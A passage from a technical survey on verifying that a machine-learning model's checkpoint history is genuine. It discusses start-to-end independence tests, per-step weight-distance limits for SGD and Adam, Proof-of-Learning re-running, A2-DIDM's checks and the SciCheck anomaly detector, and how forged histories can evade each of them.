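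Tang and colleagues also found that training had not used the published step-0 weights of some variants. The published weights were at a relative distance of about $\sqrt{2}$ from those of Pythia-160M, as expected for two independent random draws of equal length. By step 1, other weights had replaced them.

A start-to-end test on the published checkpoints would probably have flagged these histories, and correctly, because the first checkpoint did not belong to the run. But there is no sign of forgery. A verifier who gets such a result should ask the trainer for the step-1 checkpoint before judging the trainer's honesty.

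### Independence tests for pairs of models

In statistical terms, the start-to-end test is a test of independence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general version, which tests whether two models come from independent random starts. It treats everything else about the training, including the data, as fixed, so two models trained on the same text from different random starts count as independent, while a model and its fine-tuned descendant do not.

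The method relies on the fact that the neurons within a layer have no natural order. If someone swaps two neurons along with all their connections, the network computes exactly the same function. If two models are unrelated, neuron 17 of the first has no particular relation to neuron 17 of the second, so shuffling the first model's neurons should make it neither closer to the second nor further away. If the models are related, their neurons match up in order, and shuffling destroys the match.

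Zhu and colleagues make $T$ shuffled copies of the first model and count how many of them are at least as close to the second model as the original is. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies at least as close}}{T + 1}$$

With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which means that the original was closer than every copy.

The p-value is exact if the first model's initialisation and training both treat all neurons in a layer alike. Standard initialisation does this, as do SGD and Adam, but a training method that gave neurons different learning rates according to their position would not. The proof requires no assumptions about the second model.

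This suits the comparison of a first checkpoint with a last one, because the verifier can shuffle the untrained claimed start and needs to assume only that the trainer drew it at random. Shuffling also removes one source of noise, since every copy has exactly the same length as the original. In the illustration above, it would lower the standard deviation from 5.7 to 4.5 and raise the score of the honest start with $a = 0.005$ from 4.4 to about 5.6.

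Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to 21 public language models with the Llama-7B architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the tests identified all 69. For the base model Llama 2, the distance test gave p-values between 0.26 and 0.98 against four unrelated models, and 0.01, the lowest possible value, against four descendants. One of the descendants, Llemma, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself.

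Earlier researchers dismissed weight distance as unreliable because related models were sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. The formulas above suggest that the size of the weights explains this. The squared distance between unrelated models is roughly the sum of their squared lengths, so two related models with large weights can be further apart than two unrelated models with small weights. Zhu and colleagues suspect that comparing each distance with its own shuffled copies corrects for this. The fresh random starts in A2-DIDM serve the same purpose, and a verifier should not judge a start by its raw distance alone.

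Getting a p-value below 0.01 requires more copies, and reaching the five-sigma threshold of one in 3.5 million would require millions. Zhu and colleagues avoid this with a second test, which pairs each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other, as far as a one-to-one matching allows, and then checks whether the pairing follows the original order. For related models, the p-values were below $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$, roughly the smallest number the software could represent.

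Zhu and colleagues checked whether training on the same data could make two networks' weights similar enough for the tests to mistake them for networks with a shared start. They trained two models with the OLMo architecture on the same dataset from different random starts. At four points between 100 million and 18 billion tokens, the distance test gave p-values of 0.07, 0.06, 0.93 and 0.64, so none would have led to a false match at a threshold of 0.01.

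*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) reports a similar experiment with four models, one for each combination of two random seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed but different data still had clearly similar token vectors after training. Models with the same data but different seeds had no substantial correlation in their weights.

Both findings support the start-to-end test, but most of the 69 related pairs are an easier case than a verifier faces. The models in these pairs share a fully trained ancestor, and fine-tuning tends to change a model much less than the original training did. Evidence is more limited for the harder comparison, between a random start and a trained model. The four models in the seed experiment had 291 million weights and trained on at most 12 billion tokens, or only about 31,000 steps at their batch size.

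*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) instead compares how the networks behave. It feeds random vectors into a network and records which output dimensions the network favours, since even an untrained network has such preferences. After about 10 billion tokens of training, the test still linked a model to its own random start with a p-value below 0.01, while models from other seeds gave p-values above 0.01. The paper describes the preferences as detectable at any later stage of training. They may well outlast the direct trace in the weights, but Llama 2 was trained on roughly 2 trillion tokens, so the claim needs testing on much longer runs.

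The exact tests require both models to have the same architecture and neuron order, so reordering one model's neurons defeats them. Zhu and colleagues therefore offer a more robust test that compares the neurons' activity, but its output, though it behaves like a p-value, hasn't been proven to be one. The need for matching neuron order matters less for checkpoint histories than for stolen models, because training never reorders neurons. If the first and last checkpoints match only after the verifier reorders the neurons in one of them, something is wrong with the record.

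### Linking the start to the end through intermediate checkpoints

No statistic can recover a trace that weight decay has erased, but the verifier can divide the run into shorter stretches and test each one. In the run of 500,000 steps at a constant rate, $a$ is 0.0000003 over the whole run but about 0.22 over any 50,000 steps. A verifier could therefore compare the start with the checkpoint at step 50,000, that checkpoint with the one at step 100,000, and so on. This makes ten tests, each of which should pass easily. Ordinary histories contain far more checkpoints than this requires.

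Only the first link can use new random initializations as the baseline, because after 50,000 steps the weights no longer look like a random draw. The verifier could instead train several separate models to the same point and measure how far apart they are, but this multiplies the computation the verifier wanted to avoid. Zhu and colleagues' shuffled copies are much better suited because they also work for trained checkpoints.

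A chain of comparisons between consecutive checkpoints gives weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the first with the last, because two checkpoints that are both related to a third may not be related to each other. A child, for example, is related to both parents, who are usually not related to each other. Each checkpoint can therefore be related to the ones before and after it even if no training led from the first to the last, so a forged history that fails the direct test could pass every comparison in the chain.

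The direct test seems sensible wherever the claimed settings would leave enough of the first checkpoint in the last to detect. The verifier can work this out in advance from the learning rates, the decay and the number of weights. For longer runs, the links between neighbouring checkpoints can show that none is completely unrelated to the ones next to it, but the verifier then has to establish by other means that training produced the changes between them.

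### Who has the true starting weights

All of this assumes that the forger does not have the true starting weights. A forger who has them can use them as the first checkpoint, and the forged history will then pass the start-to-end test. Xie and colleagues consider a forger who has no genuine checkpoints and so cannot do this.

Chang and colleagues assume that the forger has the random seed, which is usually enough, with the right software, to regenerate the starting weights in seconds. In their more demanding setting, they produced forged histories that passed Liu and colleagues' statistical checks.

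Their assumption is often realistic. Researchers commonly publish their seeds so that others can repeat the work, and some publish the first checkpoint itself, as with Pythia. Even an unpublished seed may be easy to guess. For example, the seeds in the experiment with four models were 2 and 3.

If outsiders can obtain the initial weights, the test loses most of its value in an ownership dispute, because it can no longer distinguish the person who trained the model from someone who looked up the seed. It can still expose a first checkpoint that does not belong to the run, as in the Pythia case. The test is also of little use to a regulator who wants to know what data a developer used, because the developer has the true initial weights and will pass the test whatever it claims about the data.

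Warm starts raise a similar problem. A fine-tuned model is normally far closer to its base model than to any random start, so the comparison in A2-DIDM would be meaningless. An independence test works, but it shows only that two models share ancestry. If two companies separately fine-tuned the same public model, each company's final weights would appear related to both the public model and the other company's final weights.

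A trainer who expects to need the test later can prepare for it with almost no extra work by choosing a long random seed, keeping the seed and the first checkpoint private, and publishing a commitment to both before training begins. In a later dispute, they can reveal both to show that they had the true first checkpoint before the finished model existed.

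## Checking the distances between neighbouring checkpoints

Training moves the weights in many small steps, so neighbouring checkpoints in a genuine history cannot lie very far apart. The continuity test flags a history if any two neighbours lie further apart than the claimed training could have moved the weights. Choi and colleagues include a simple form of this test among verifiers' existing tools. The verifier plots the weight distance between each checkpoint and the next, looks for outliers, and re-runs the training for any suspicious-looking stretch.

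A plot shows which gaps are unusual for the run, but not whether training could have produced them. To decide that, the verifier needs an upper limit on how far the weights could have moved between checkpoints, which it can calculate from the claimed training settings.

### How far plain SGD can move the weights

One step of SGD moves the weights by the learning rate times the length of the gradient. Over an interval of $k$ steps, the net movement can't exceed the sum of the individual steps:

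$$\lVert W_{t+k} - W_t \rVert \;\le\; \sum_{s=t}^{t+k-1} \eta_s \lVert g_s \rVert \;\le\; k\,\eta\,G$$

Here $g_s$ is the gradient at step $s$, $\eta$ is the highest learning rate in the interval, and $G$ is the length of the longest gradient. With $\eta = 0.1$, $G = 1$ and a checkpoint every 390 steps, the limit is 39.

The training record contains the learning rates but usually not $G$. Many trainers use gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, in which case $G$ is that length. Otherwise the verifier has to estimate $G$ by computing gradients at some of the checkpoints. This requires the training data, and the estimate can miss a longer gradient between those checkpoints.

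Momentum raises the limit because, at a setting of 0.9, a long series of gradients in the same direction can make a step ten times as long. Weight decay adds at most $\eta\lambda\lVert W \rVert$ per step, which is usually small by comparison.

The formula also gives a very loose limit, because it allows for every step pointing the same way. If the steps were all at right angles, their squared lengths would add up, and the weights would move only $\eta G \sqrt{k}$, or about 2 instead of 39. Real training probably falls between these extremes. A gap can therefore be many times larger than normal for the run and still be within the limit.

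### How far Adam can move them

Adam and its relatives adjust the size of the step separately for each weight. They keep a running average $\hat m$ of the weight's gradients and another, $\hat v$, of the squared gradients, and change the weight by

$$\Delta = -\,\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

If all the gradients were a hundred times larger, the numerator and denominator would both grow a hundredfold and the step would stay the same, so the verifier doesn't need to know $G$.

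*Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the optimiser, gives $\eta$ as the approximate limit on how far one weight can move in one step. Most steps are smaller, because gradients that keep changing sign cancel out in $\hat m$ but not in $\hat v$. A step can exceed the limit when the weight's gradient was zero at every earlier step, as can happen with the weights for a rare word in a language model. At the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, which control how quickly old gradients fade from the two averages, such a weight moves about $3.2\,\eta$.

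Even that is not the strict maximum. *Generalization error bounds for iterative learning algorithms with bounded updates* (2023) proves a limit that holds for any sequence of gradients:

$$|\Delta| \le c\,\eta, \qquad c = \frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}\,\sqrt{1-\beta_1^2/\beta_2}}$$

At the same settings, $c$ is about 7.3. A weight gets close to this limit only if its gradient grows by about 11% at every step. For the weight to stay there for 100 steps, its gradient would have to grow about 34,000-fold, so an ordinary run would not stay anywhere near the strict limit for long.

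If each of $d$ weights moves at most $c\,\eta$ per step, the whole vector moves at most

$$\lVert W_{t+k} - W_t \rVert \le c\,\eta\,k\sqrt{d}$$

*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) applies a limit of this kind to a very small case, in which Adam fits eight numbers for each user of a language model in ten steps. At the start of a run, when Adam's averages are new, $c$ is much smaller, and it stays below 1.044 for all ten steps. The total movement is therefore at most 28.8 times the learning rate, which is between 0.029 and 0.230 for the rates in the paper's experiments.

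For a full network, $\sqrt{d}$ makes the limit much larger. The table gives the limits for an invented network with a million weights. SGD uses a learning rate of 0.1 and gradients clipped to length 1, and Adam uses a learning rate of 0.0003. For comparison, two unrelated random starts with $\sigma = 0.05$ would be about 71 apart.

| Checkpoint interval | SGD | SGD, momentum 0.9 | Adam, $c = 1$ | Adam, strict limit |
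|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 steps | 1 | 10 | 3 | 22 |
| 100 steps | 10 | 100 | 30 | 218 |
| 390 steps | 39 | 390 | 117 | 851 |

Once the limit exceeds 71, the test can't rule out a jump between unrelated random weights. This happens after about 700 steps for plain SGD, 70 with momentum, 235 for Adam at $c = 1$ and 32 under the strict limit. A larger network would not help with Adam, because the limit and the distance between unrelated random weights both grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

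A verifier can do much better by checking each weight separately, because Adam's limit applies to each one. At an interval of 100 steps, the strict limit allows a single weight to move by about 0.22. About 2,000 of the million weights would differ by more than that between two unrelated Gaussian initialisations. This check would therefore flag a jump from one initialisation to the other, even though the jump's total length of 71 is well below the limit of 218. Weight decay barely changes the calculation, because at $\lambda = 0.1$ it moves a weight of 0.05 by only half a percent of $\eta$ per step.

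When the trainer used Adam, or SGD with clipping, checking these limits requires only the checkpoints and the settings, so unlike re-running, it lets the trainer keep the data private. Differences between GPUs also hardly matter, because the limits hold whatever the gradients are. But the limits are only as reliable as the learning rates in the training record. If the trainer claims twice the real rate, the limit doubles, so the verifier should also check whether the network could have trained successfully at the claimed rate.

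### Re-running the largest updates first

Jia and colleagues instead use the distances to decide which parts of the training to re-run. In Proof-of-Learning, the verifier measures the distance between every pair of neighbouring checkpoints and re-runs the $Q$ largest updates in each epoch. It rejects the record if any re-run error exceeds the tolerance. The verifier sets no limit on the distances themselves, so a large update is acceptable if the verifier can reproduce it.

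Jia and colleagues give two reasons for checking the largest updates first. Genuine updates tend to be small, since trainers choose learning rates that avoid overshooting, and any error a forger introduces should be easier to detect in a large update. Sorting the updates by size also takes little computation. Measuring a distance takes about three arithmetic operations per weight, while a training step on a batch of 128 examples takes at least several hundred per weight.

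How much training the verifier must re-run depends on how often the trainer saved checkpoints. If checkpoints are $k$ steps apart and the verifier re-runs the $Q$ largest intervals in each epoch of $S$ steps, it repeats a fraction $Qk/S$ of the training. With $S = 390$ and $Q = 1$, that is 0.26% if there is a checkpoint at every step, and 10% if there is one every 39 steps. With one checkpoint per epoch, each epoch contains a single interval, so the verifier would repeat the entire run unless it ranked the intervals over longer blocks. The same applies to a language model that sees most of its training text only once.

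### A history joined from two separate runs

Jia and colleagues tested the method on histories made by joining two genuine but separate runs. The first part began at a valid random start and the second ended at the final model. Every update within each part was real, so only the jump between them was false. They used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, with a checkpoint at every step, and varied the length of the first part.

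The first checkpoint of such a history passes the tests for a fresh random start. If weight decay has erased the true start, the start-to-end test also fails to flag the history, but the distance between the two checkpoints at the join can still expose the forgery.

The jump was about as large as the distance between two separately trained models (the reference distance) and far larger than any genuine update. The squared distance between unrelated models is roughly the sum of the squared lengths of their weight vectors, so the jump is never much shorter than the weight vector after the join, however many steps the first part contains.

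Re-running the largest update in each epoch was enough to find the join. Over 200 epochs, that takes 200 training steps, compared with 78,000 for the whole run.

If the verifier instead picked one step at random from each epoch, it would do the same amount of work and almost certainly miss the join. Each epoch has 390 steps, and only the pick from the epoch containing the join could find it, so the chance of finding it is 1 in 390, or about 0.26%. Picking 200 different steps at random from the whole run gives the same chance, since $200/78{,}000 = 1/390$. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false step at random, the verifier would have to re-run 95% of the training.

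Random checks complement the other way of choosing updates because they are much better at finding errors spread throughout a history. If 5% of the updates were false, 200 random picks would have a more than 99.99% chance of finding at least one.

Jia and colleagues point out that checking only the largest updates can miss a false one. If every epoch contains a few very large genuine updates, the verifier can use up a small budget on them before reaching the false one. They suggest increasing $Q$, re-running some randomly chosen updates as well, and measuring the model's performance at intervals, since very large updates would probably damage it.

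The random checks would add little against a single join, for the reason above. A larger $Q$ helps only if it exceeds the number of large genuine updates. Measuring performance seems more promising, because such updates should damage it. The verifier can also compare every gap with the limit from the claimed settings, regardless of how the updates rank. A gap above the limit is a reason to ask for an explanation but doesn't prove forgery, because honest runs can also jump, for instance when a trainer returns to an earlier checkpoint after a failure.

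The experiment saved a checkpoint at every step, the interval at which the join is easiest to detect. Saving ResNet-50's 23 million weights at each of 78,000 steps would take about 7 terabytes in the usual 32-bit format, or half that in the 16-bit format that Jia and colleagues used for storage. With longer intervals, the jump stays about the same size while the genuine movement between checkpoints grows. By the estimates above, the weights could move 20 to 390 times as far in 390 steps as in one. The join may well still stand out, but by a much smaller margin than in the experiment.

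### The neighbour check in A2-DIDM

A2-DIDM also has a check on neighbouring checkpoints. Xie and colleagues start from the same reasoning, that at a small learning rate each checkpoint should differ only slightly from the one before. For a layer with weights $W_i$ and bias $b_i$ at checkpoint $i$, they require

$$\sqrt{(b_i - b_{i-1})^2 + \left(\lVert W_i \rVert^2 - \lVert W_{i-1} \rVert^2\right)^2} < \delta$$

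where $\delta$ is a threshold. They call this "monotonicity of weight checkpoint distribution", although the formula doesn't require anything to rise or fall steadily.

As written, the formula compares the biases and the squared lengths of the two weight vectors, but not the weights themselves. The vectors $(3, 4)$ and $(-3, -4)$ are 10 apart, but the check would treat them as identical because both have length 5.

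Large random vectors normally agree this closely in length. If a layer has a million weights drawn independently with $\sigma = 0.05$, its squared length is close to $d\sigma^2 = 2{,}500$, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. Two unrelated draws therefore typically differ in squared length by a few units, or less than 0.5%, but the distance between them is about $\sqrt{2 \times 2{,}500} \approx 71$.

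The check can even rank a harmless update as worse than a jump to unrelated weights. If an update makes every weight in the layer 0.2% larger, the weights move a distance of only 0.1, but the squared length rises by about 10, which is more than the usual difference between two unrelated draws.

Agreement in length therefore can't replace weight distance. The relation between them runs in one direction only:

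$$\big|\,\lVert W \rVert - \lVert W' \rVert\,\big| \le \lVert W - W' \rVert$$

If the weight vectors of neighbouring checkpoints differ greatly in length, the weights must have moved at least as far as that difference, which can give a verifier good reason for suspicion. The check can't distinguish a very small move from a very large one when the lengths agree.

The table shows the largest difference between neighbouring checkpoints that Xie and colleagues measured in honest and forged histories. The last column shows forgeries whose first and last checkpoints are related. An asterisk marks the histories that the check flagged.

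| Network and data | Honest | Forged, unrelated random start | Forged, start not random | Forged, related start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.200 | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.109 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.166 | 0.005 | 0.054 | 0.100 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 0.004 | 0.048 | 0.117* |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.095* |
| DPCNN, Yahoo Answers (text) | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.051* |

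For ResNet-18 and LeNet, the honest history had a larger value than any of the forged ones, so any threshold that rejected a forgery would also reject the honest history. On the other three networks, the check caught only the forgeries with a related start. Forgeries with an unrelated random start had smaller values than the honest history on all five networks, and the smallest values overall on four of them.

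In the repeated trials, the check accepted every honest history but also 66.0% of the forged ones. Combining it with the start-to-end test reduced that figure to 33.9%, and combining it with the checks on the first checkpoint reduced the figure to 9.4%. The check is still useful, since only all the checks together rejected every forgery. But the evidence comes from only three kinds of forgery, and the formula gives little reason to expect similar results on other kinds.

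An obvious improvement would be to replace the difference in squared lengths with $\lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert$. This takes only one more subtraction per weight, and A2-DIDM already computes such a distance for its start-to-end test. The check would then detect a join between unrelated runs, at least when the checkpoints are close enough together. Small steps are necessary but don't prove that a history is genuine, because the gaps in a forged history can all be small too, as Chang and colleagues point out.

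## Checking the path as a whole

A forged history can keep every gap small, so the verifier also needs to check whether the checkpoints together form a path that SGD would take. To do this, the verifier looks at the direction of the steps, how their lengths change over the run, and how well the network performs at each checkpoint.

### The shape of an honest run

Let $u_i = W_{i+1} - W_i$ be the change in the weights between two neighbouring checkpoints. The angle $\theta_i$ between one change and the next measures how sharply the path bends:

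$$\cos\theta_i = \frac{u_i \cdot u_{i+1}}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert u_{i+1} \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the path continues straight, 0 means it turns at a right angle, and a negative value means it partly doubles back.

There is no single correct value for honest training, because the result depends heavily on the checkpoint interval. Suppose the trainer uses momentum of 0.9 and saves every step. Each step then carries over 90% of the previous one, so even if the batches gave completely unrelated gradients, the cosine would be about 0.9. Now suppose the network has stopped improving, the learning rate is constant, and the checkpoints are thousands of steps apart. The weights jitter around a fixed point, and each checkpoint is more or less an independent draw with some variance $v$ per weight. Neighbouring changes share one checkpoint with opposite signs, which gives

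$$\cos\theta_i \approx \frac{-v}{2v} = -\frac{1}{2}$$

A verifier who expected a smooth curve would reject this run, although it is perfectly honest.

The claimed learning rates determine how much the path should slow down. If the rate falls linearly from its peak to zero, the first tenth of the run receives 19% of the total learning rate and the last tenth only 1%. If the steps are otherwise alike, the weights move about 19 times as far in the first tenth as in the last when the steps all point in the same direction, and about 16 times as far when they are at right angles to each other. Reversing the order of the checkpoints would make the path speed up instead. But a run at a constant rate may not slow down at all, so the verifier has to derive the expected pattern from the training record.

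Accuracy is simpler to check. The verifier runs each checkpoint on some test examples, which needs no training data and little computation. The first checkpoint should do no better than guessing, the last should match the finished model, and accuracy should trend upward in between. The verifier shouldn't require a rise at every checkpoint, since SGD is noisy and small drops are normal.

### Sorting the checkpoints of 500 runs

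In *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress*, Schürholt and Borth (2020) tested how much of this shape one can recover from weight distances alone. They trained two tiny networks to recognise handwritten digits, each from 250 random seeds with all other settings fixed, and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. Then they shuffled the checkpoints and tried to sort them.

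They used single-linkage clustering to separate the runs. It starts with every checkpoint in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other. They stopped at 250 groups and measured purity, the share of a group's checkpoints that come from its most common run. They then sorted each run's checkpoints by decreasing distance to recover their order, assuming that steps shrink as training goes on.

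| | Convolutional network | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1,376 | 2,160 |
| Purity | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Neighbouring epochs in the right order | 69% | 36% |
| Epochs in order from the start, on average | 20.2 | 4.5 |

The separation was perfect for both networks, and purity was still 1.0 when each checkpoint was reduced to 50 numbers. At that size, 68% of the convolutional network's neighbouring epochs were in the right order. With only five numbers per checkpoint, purity fell to 0.47 for the convolutional network and 0.84 for the other network.

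Recovering the order worked much less well, especially for the fully connected network, whose steps were still fairly large at the end of training. Schürholt and Borth suggest that these networks had not converged, or that their weights kept moving without changing what the networks did. Either would break the assumption that later steps are shorter. A verifier has an easier task because it only has to check the order the trainer states, but given this result, it should not assume that steps always shrink.

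Schürholt and Borth also describe the paths as smooth, though they judged this from two-dimensional maps and did not measure curvature. They attribute the smoothness to momentum, which seems unlikely to explain it from one epoch to the next. An epoch of 60,000 images in batches of 12 is 5,000 steps, and at a momentum of 0.9 less than 1% of a step's influence remains after 50 steps. If the paths are smooth from epoch to epoch, the gradients must keep pointing in similar directions. They also suggest that a sudden bend could indicate a change in the training data, and that a fine-tuned model would appear as a branch leaving the main path. They left both hypotheses for later work.

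The study supports the reasoning behind the continuity test, since a checkpoint from another run would be far from its supposed neighbours even when the two runs differ only in their seeds. However, all 500 histories were genuine, so the study contains no evidence about forgeries.

### The six properties of a model chain

Liu and colleagues test ownership by checking whether the path is plausible. The checkpoint history, which they call a model chain, must have six properties that, they argue, honest training produces naturally. A forger might reproduce some of these properties, but reproducing all six should be difficult without doing the training. They tested the scheme against various forgeries, including ones designed with full knowledge of the six properties, and concluded that it was robust.

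Other researchers describe two of the properties. Xie and colleagues adopted one for A2-DIDM, that each layer's initial weights should fit a two-component Gaussian mixture. Chang and colleagues explain that the largest distance between successive checkpoints should be smaller in an honest chain than in a forged one. A forger who has to reach given final weights with less work may need bigger jumps.

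Combining checks helps most when each one catches forgeries that the others miss. In the experiments on A2-DIDM, its three checks, used singly, let through 66.9%, 29.2% and 66.0% of the forged histories. If the checks' errors had been independent, about 13% of the forgeries would have passed all three. None did, because each check was good at catching a different kind of forgery and together they covered every kind in the experiment. Adding more checks would not stop a forgery that was close enough to honest training in every respect.

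### An honest history with the larger jump

Chang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, saved checkpoints five epochs apart, and ran Liu and colleagues' scheme on the honest history and on a forged one. Five of the six properties had the same values for both. Only the largest step differed, at 0.021 in the honest history and 0.019 in the forged one.

The forged history's largest step was smaller than the honest history's, so no threshold on the largest step could have accepted the honest history and rejected the forged one. In an ownership dispute, where the verifier has both records, a decision based only on the largest step would favour the forger.

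A difference of 0.002 in one pair of histories is small, and another honest run might have come out below 0.019. But the property has a more basic weakness. If the first and last checkpoints are a distance $D$ apart and there are $m$ equal intervals between them, then

$$\text{largest step} \;\ge\; \frac{D}{m}$$

with equality only for a straight path at constant speed. A path whose steps are all equal and at right angles to one another has steps of $D/\sqrt{m}$. For 200 epochs with a checkpoint every five, $m$ is 40, so the straight path has steps of $0.025D$ and the wandering one about $0.16D$. Honest training wanders, so a rule that prefers the smaller step can prefer a path that is too direct to be real. A verifier should be suspicious of steps that are too short for the claimed training as well as of ones that are too long.

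Saving checkpoints less often makes the problem worse. Five epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 are 1,950 steps, in which honest training can move the weights roughly 2 to 5 times as far as in one epoch. The upper limit on the distance between checkpoints has to rise accordingly, and the verifier sees only a fifth as many points on the path. Liu and colleagues assumed that trainers save every epoch, which Chang and colleagues consider too burdensome. Saving that often is manageable for small image classifiers, since 200 checkpoints of ResNet-18 take about 9 gigabytes, but the objection is stronger for large language models.

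The other change was that Chang and colleagues allowed the forger all of the data and the true starting weights. Liu and colleagues had assumed a forger who has much less data than the trainer, for example no more than 10% of it, and does not know the starting weights. The data limit matters because a network trained on a tenth of the examples will probably take a noticeably different path from one trained on all of them.

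Chang and colleagues changed the checkpoint interval, the data and the knowledge of the starting point together, so we can't tell from their experiment which change defeated the scheme. It may still work for a trainer who saves every epoch, trains on private data and keeps the seed secret, but a verifier who can't confirm those conditions shouldn't rely on it. Chang and colleagues abandoned the shape of the path as a test and proposed checking the weights for traces of the training data instead.

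### A neural network as the judge

A verifier could train a network to recognise honest training instead of choosing properties by hand. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SciCheck* for scientists who want to confirm each other's results. The trainer publishes the full settings of a run before starting it. The verifier then does its own run with those settings and compares the trainer's run against it.

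The judge works on snapshots, which are much smaller than checkpoints. The trainer records a snapshot after every batch. Each one contains 15 or 16 numbers, made up of 13 statistics and one more for each layer tracked. They include the loss, the lengths of the gradient and of the weight vector, and the distance the weights have just moved. Because these numbers are summaries, the verifier can compare runs that started from different random weights. But the trainer has to collect them during training, so the method can't be applied to an old history that consists only of checkpoints.

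The verifier's decision rests on three checks:

- The judge, a type of network called an Anomaly Transformer, learns from the verifier's own snapshots what normal stretches of 30 steps look like. It gives each step of the submitted run an anomaly score, and the verifier rejects the run if more than 30% of the steps score above a limit that only 1% of the verifier's own held-out steps exceeded.
- The effective signal measures how far the entries of the gradient agree in sign. The verifier rejects a run whose average is below 40% of its own.
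- A replay check looks for snapshots that nearly repeat those from one epoch earlier.

The effective signal has a simple theory. If $\bar g$ is the mean of the gradient's entries and $\overline{g^2}$ the mean of their squares, it is

$$q = \frac{\bar g^2}{\overline{g^2}}$$

Reversing the signs of a random share $s$ of the entries does not change their squares but shrinks the mean to $(1-2s)\,\bar g$, so $q$ is multiplied by $(1-2s)^2$. It falls to 64% of its original value when 10% of the signs are reversed, and to 16% when 30% are. The cut-off should therefore detect tampering once $s$ exceeds about 0.14 to 0.18. In the experiments, it detected every run with 30% or 50% of the signs reversed. With 10% reversed, it detected none on two of the three kinds of network and 29% on the third.

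Nguyen and colleagues used three networks with about 100,000 to 500,000 weights: a fully connected classifier, a convolutional classifier and an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input). Their main experiment had 1,620 submitted runs. Some were honest, and the others had reversed gradient signs, corrupted training labels, or stretches of training that never took place.

They also re-ran ten randomly chosen stretches of 50 steps from each submission. With these re-runs included, SciCheck rejected every run with reversed signs or corrupted labels, and the only honest runs it rejected were 4.4% of the convolutional ones. It failed to catch 31% to 47% of the runs that left out 10% of the training, at most 4% of those that left out 30%, and none of those that left out 50%. The F1 scores, which combine the share of bad runs caught with the share of rejections that were correct,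 were 0.966, 0.906 and 0.976 out of 1.

Nearly all of that success came from re-running. On its own, the Anomaly Transformer rejected almost nothing at the original settings, with F1 scores of 0.000, 0.000 and 0.012. A verifier who rejected every run would score 0.40. Nguyen and colleagues then tuned every detector separately for each kind of network, aiming to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs, and compared the Anomaly Transformer with two standard anomaly detectors, the One-Class SVM and the Isolation Forest.

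| Detector, after tuning | Fully connected | Convolutional | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer and effective signal | 0.558 | 0.433 | 0.609 |
| One-Class SVM and effective signal | 0.511 | 0.417 | 0.606 |
| Isolation Forest and effective signal | 0.507 | 0.415 | 0.597 |
| Effective signal alone | 0.460 | 0.420 | 0.535 |
| Transformer alone | 0.404 | 0.108 | 0.489 |
| One-Class SVM alone | 0.328 | 0.157 | 0.510 |
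| Isolation Forest alone | 0.199 | 0.155 | 0.417 |

With the effective signal added, the transformer did best on all three networks, but on two of them it beat the simpler detectors with the same signal by 0.02 or less. Without the signal, it beat the One-Class SVM only on the fully connected network.

The results on missing training matter most for detecting forged histories, and they are poor. Given one run with missing training and one honest run, each of the three detectors rated the first as more anomalous at most 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Changing the threshold can't help if the scores are that similar. The transformer did much better with corrupted labels, scoring 98% for the fully connected network and 100% for the autoencoder. It can apparently recognise real training that went wrong, but not a record that resembles successful training.

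Part of the problem is that the trainer reports the statistics, and nothing connects them to the submitted model. Nguyen and colleagues propose recomputing the statistics for the stretches of training that the verifier re-runs and comparing them with the reported ones, but they have not tested this.

Relying on a single reference run also causes errors. On new seeds, the tuned judges rejected 5.2%, 6.7% and 9.6% of honest runs on average, above the intended 5%, mostly because one judge for each kind of network had learned from an unusual run. Because of the reference run, verification also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, which is tolerable for a network that trains in seconds but impractical for a large language model.

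### Does distillation leave irregular steps?

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Xie and colleagues claim that a history made this way shows unusually large changes between neighbouring checkpoints. They attribute this to the student fitting the teacher's outputs, so that its path no longer depends only on the smooth updates of SGD.

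This explanation is weak, because a student normally learns by SGD too. Distillation changes the loss function, but with Adam or clipped gradients, the limits on a single step don't depend on the loss. A teacher's outputs could make the gradients steadier, since they contain more information about each example than a label does.

Among the A2-DIDM forgeries, only the distilled histories had related first and last checkpoints. In the neighbour check, their largest change was 2 to 3.5 times the largest change in the honest history for AlexNet, VGG-16 and the text classifier, but only about 0.6 times for ResNet-18 and LeNet. These figures don't measure how far the weights moved, because the check compares only lengths.

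In repeated trials, the same check rejected 34% of all forgeries. A third of the forgeries were distilled, so the check would reject about this share if it caught every distilled history and hardly any others. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the two networks on which the distilled history had the smaller change.

The students' training also differed from the trainer's in more than the loss. The students learned from a dataset a fifth as large, with labels for only half of it. Fewer examples normally mean fewer steps per epoch, which should make the changes smaller, so something else must explain the large ones. The cause could be a difference in the learning rate or in how the student's training began. A proper test of the claim would require training a student and an ordinary network with the same data, settings and number of steps, then comparing the actual weight distances.

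When the dispute is about a particular set of weights, a better way to deal with many distilled histories is to compare the last checkpoint with the disputed model and reject the history if they don't match. These histories passed the start-to-end test, which suggests that each ended at the student's own weights. A student that starts from an independent random draw ends up with different weights from its teacher, even if it gives nearly the same answers.

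## Re-running parts of the training

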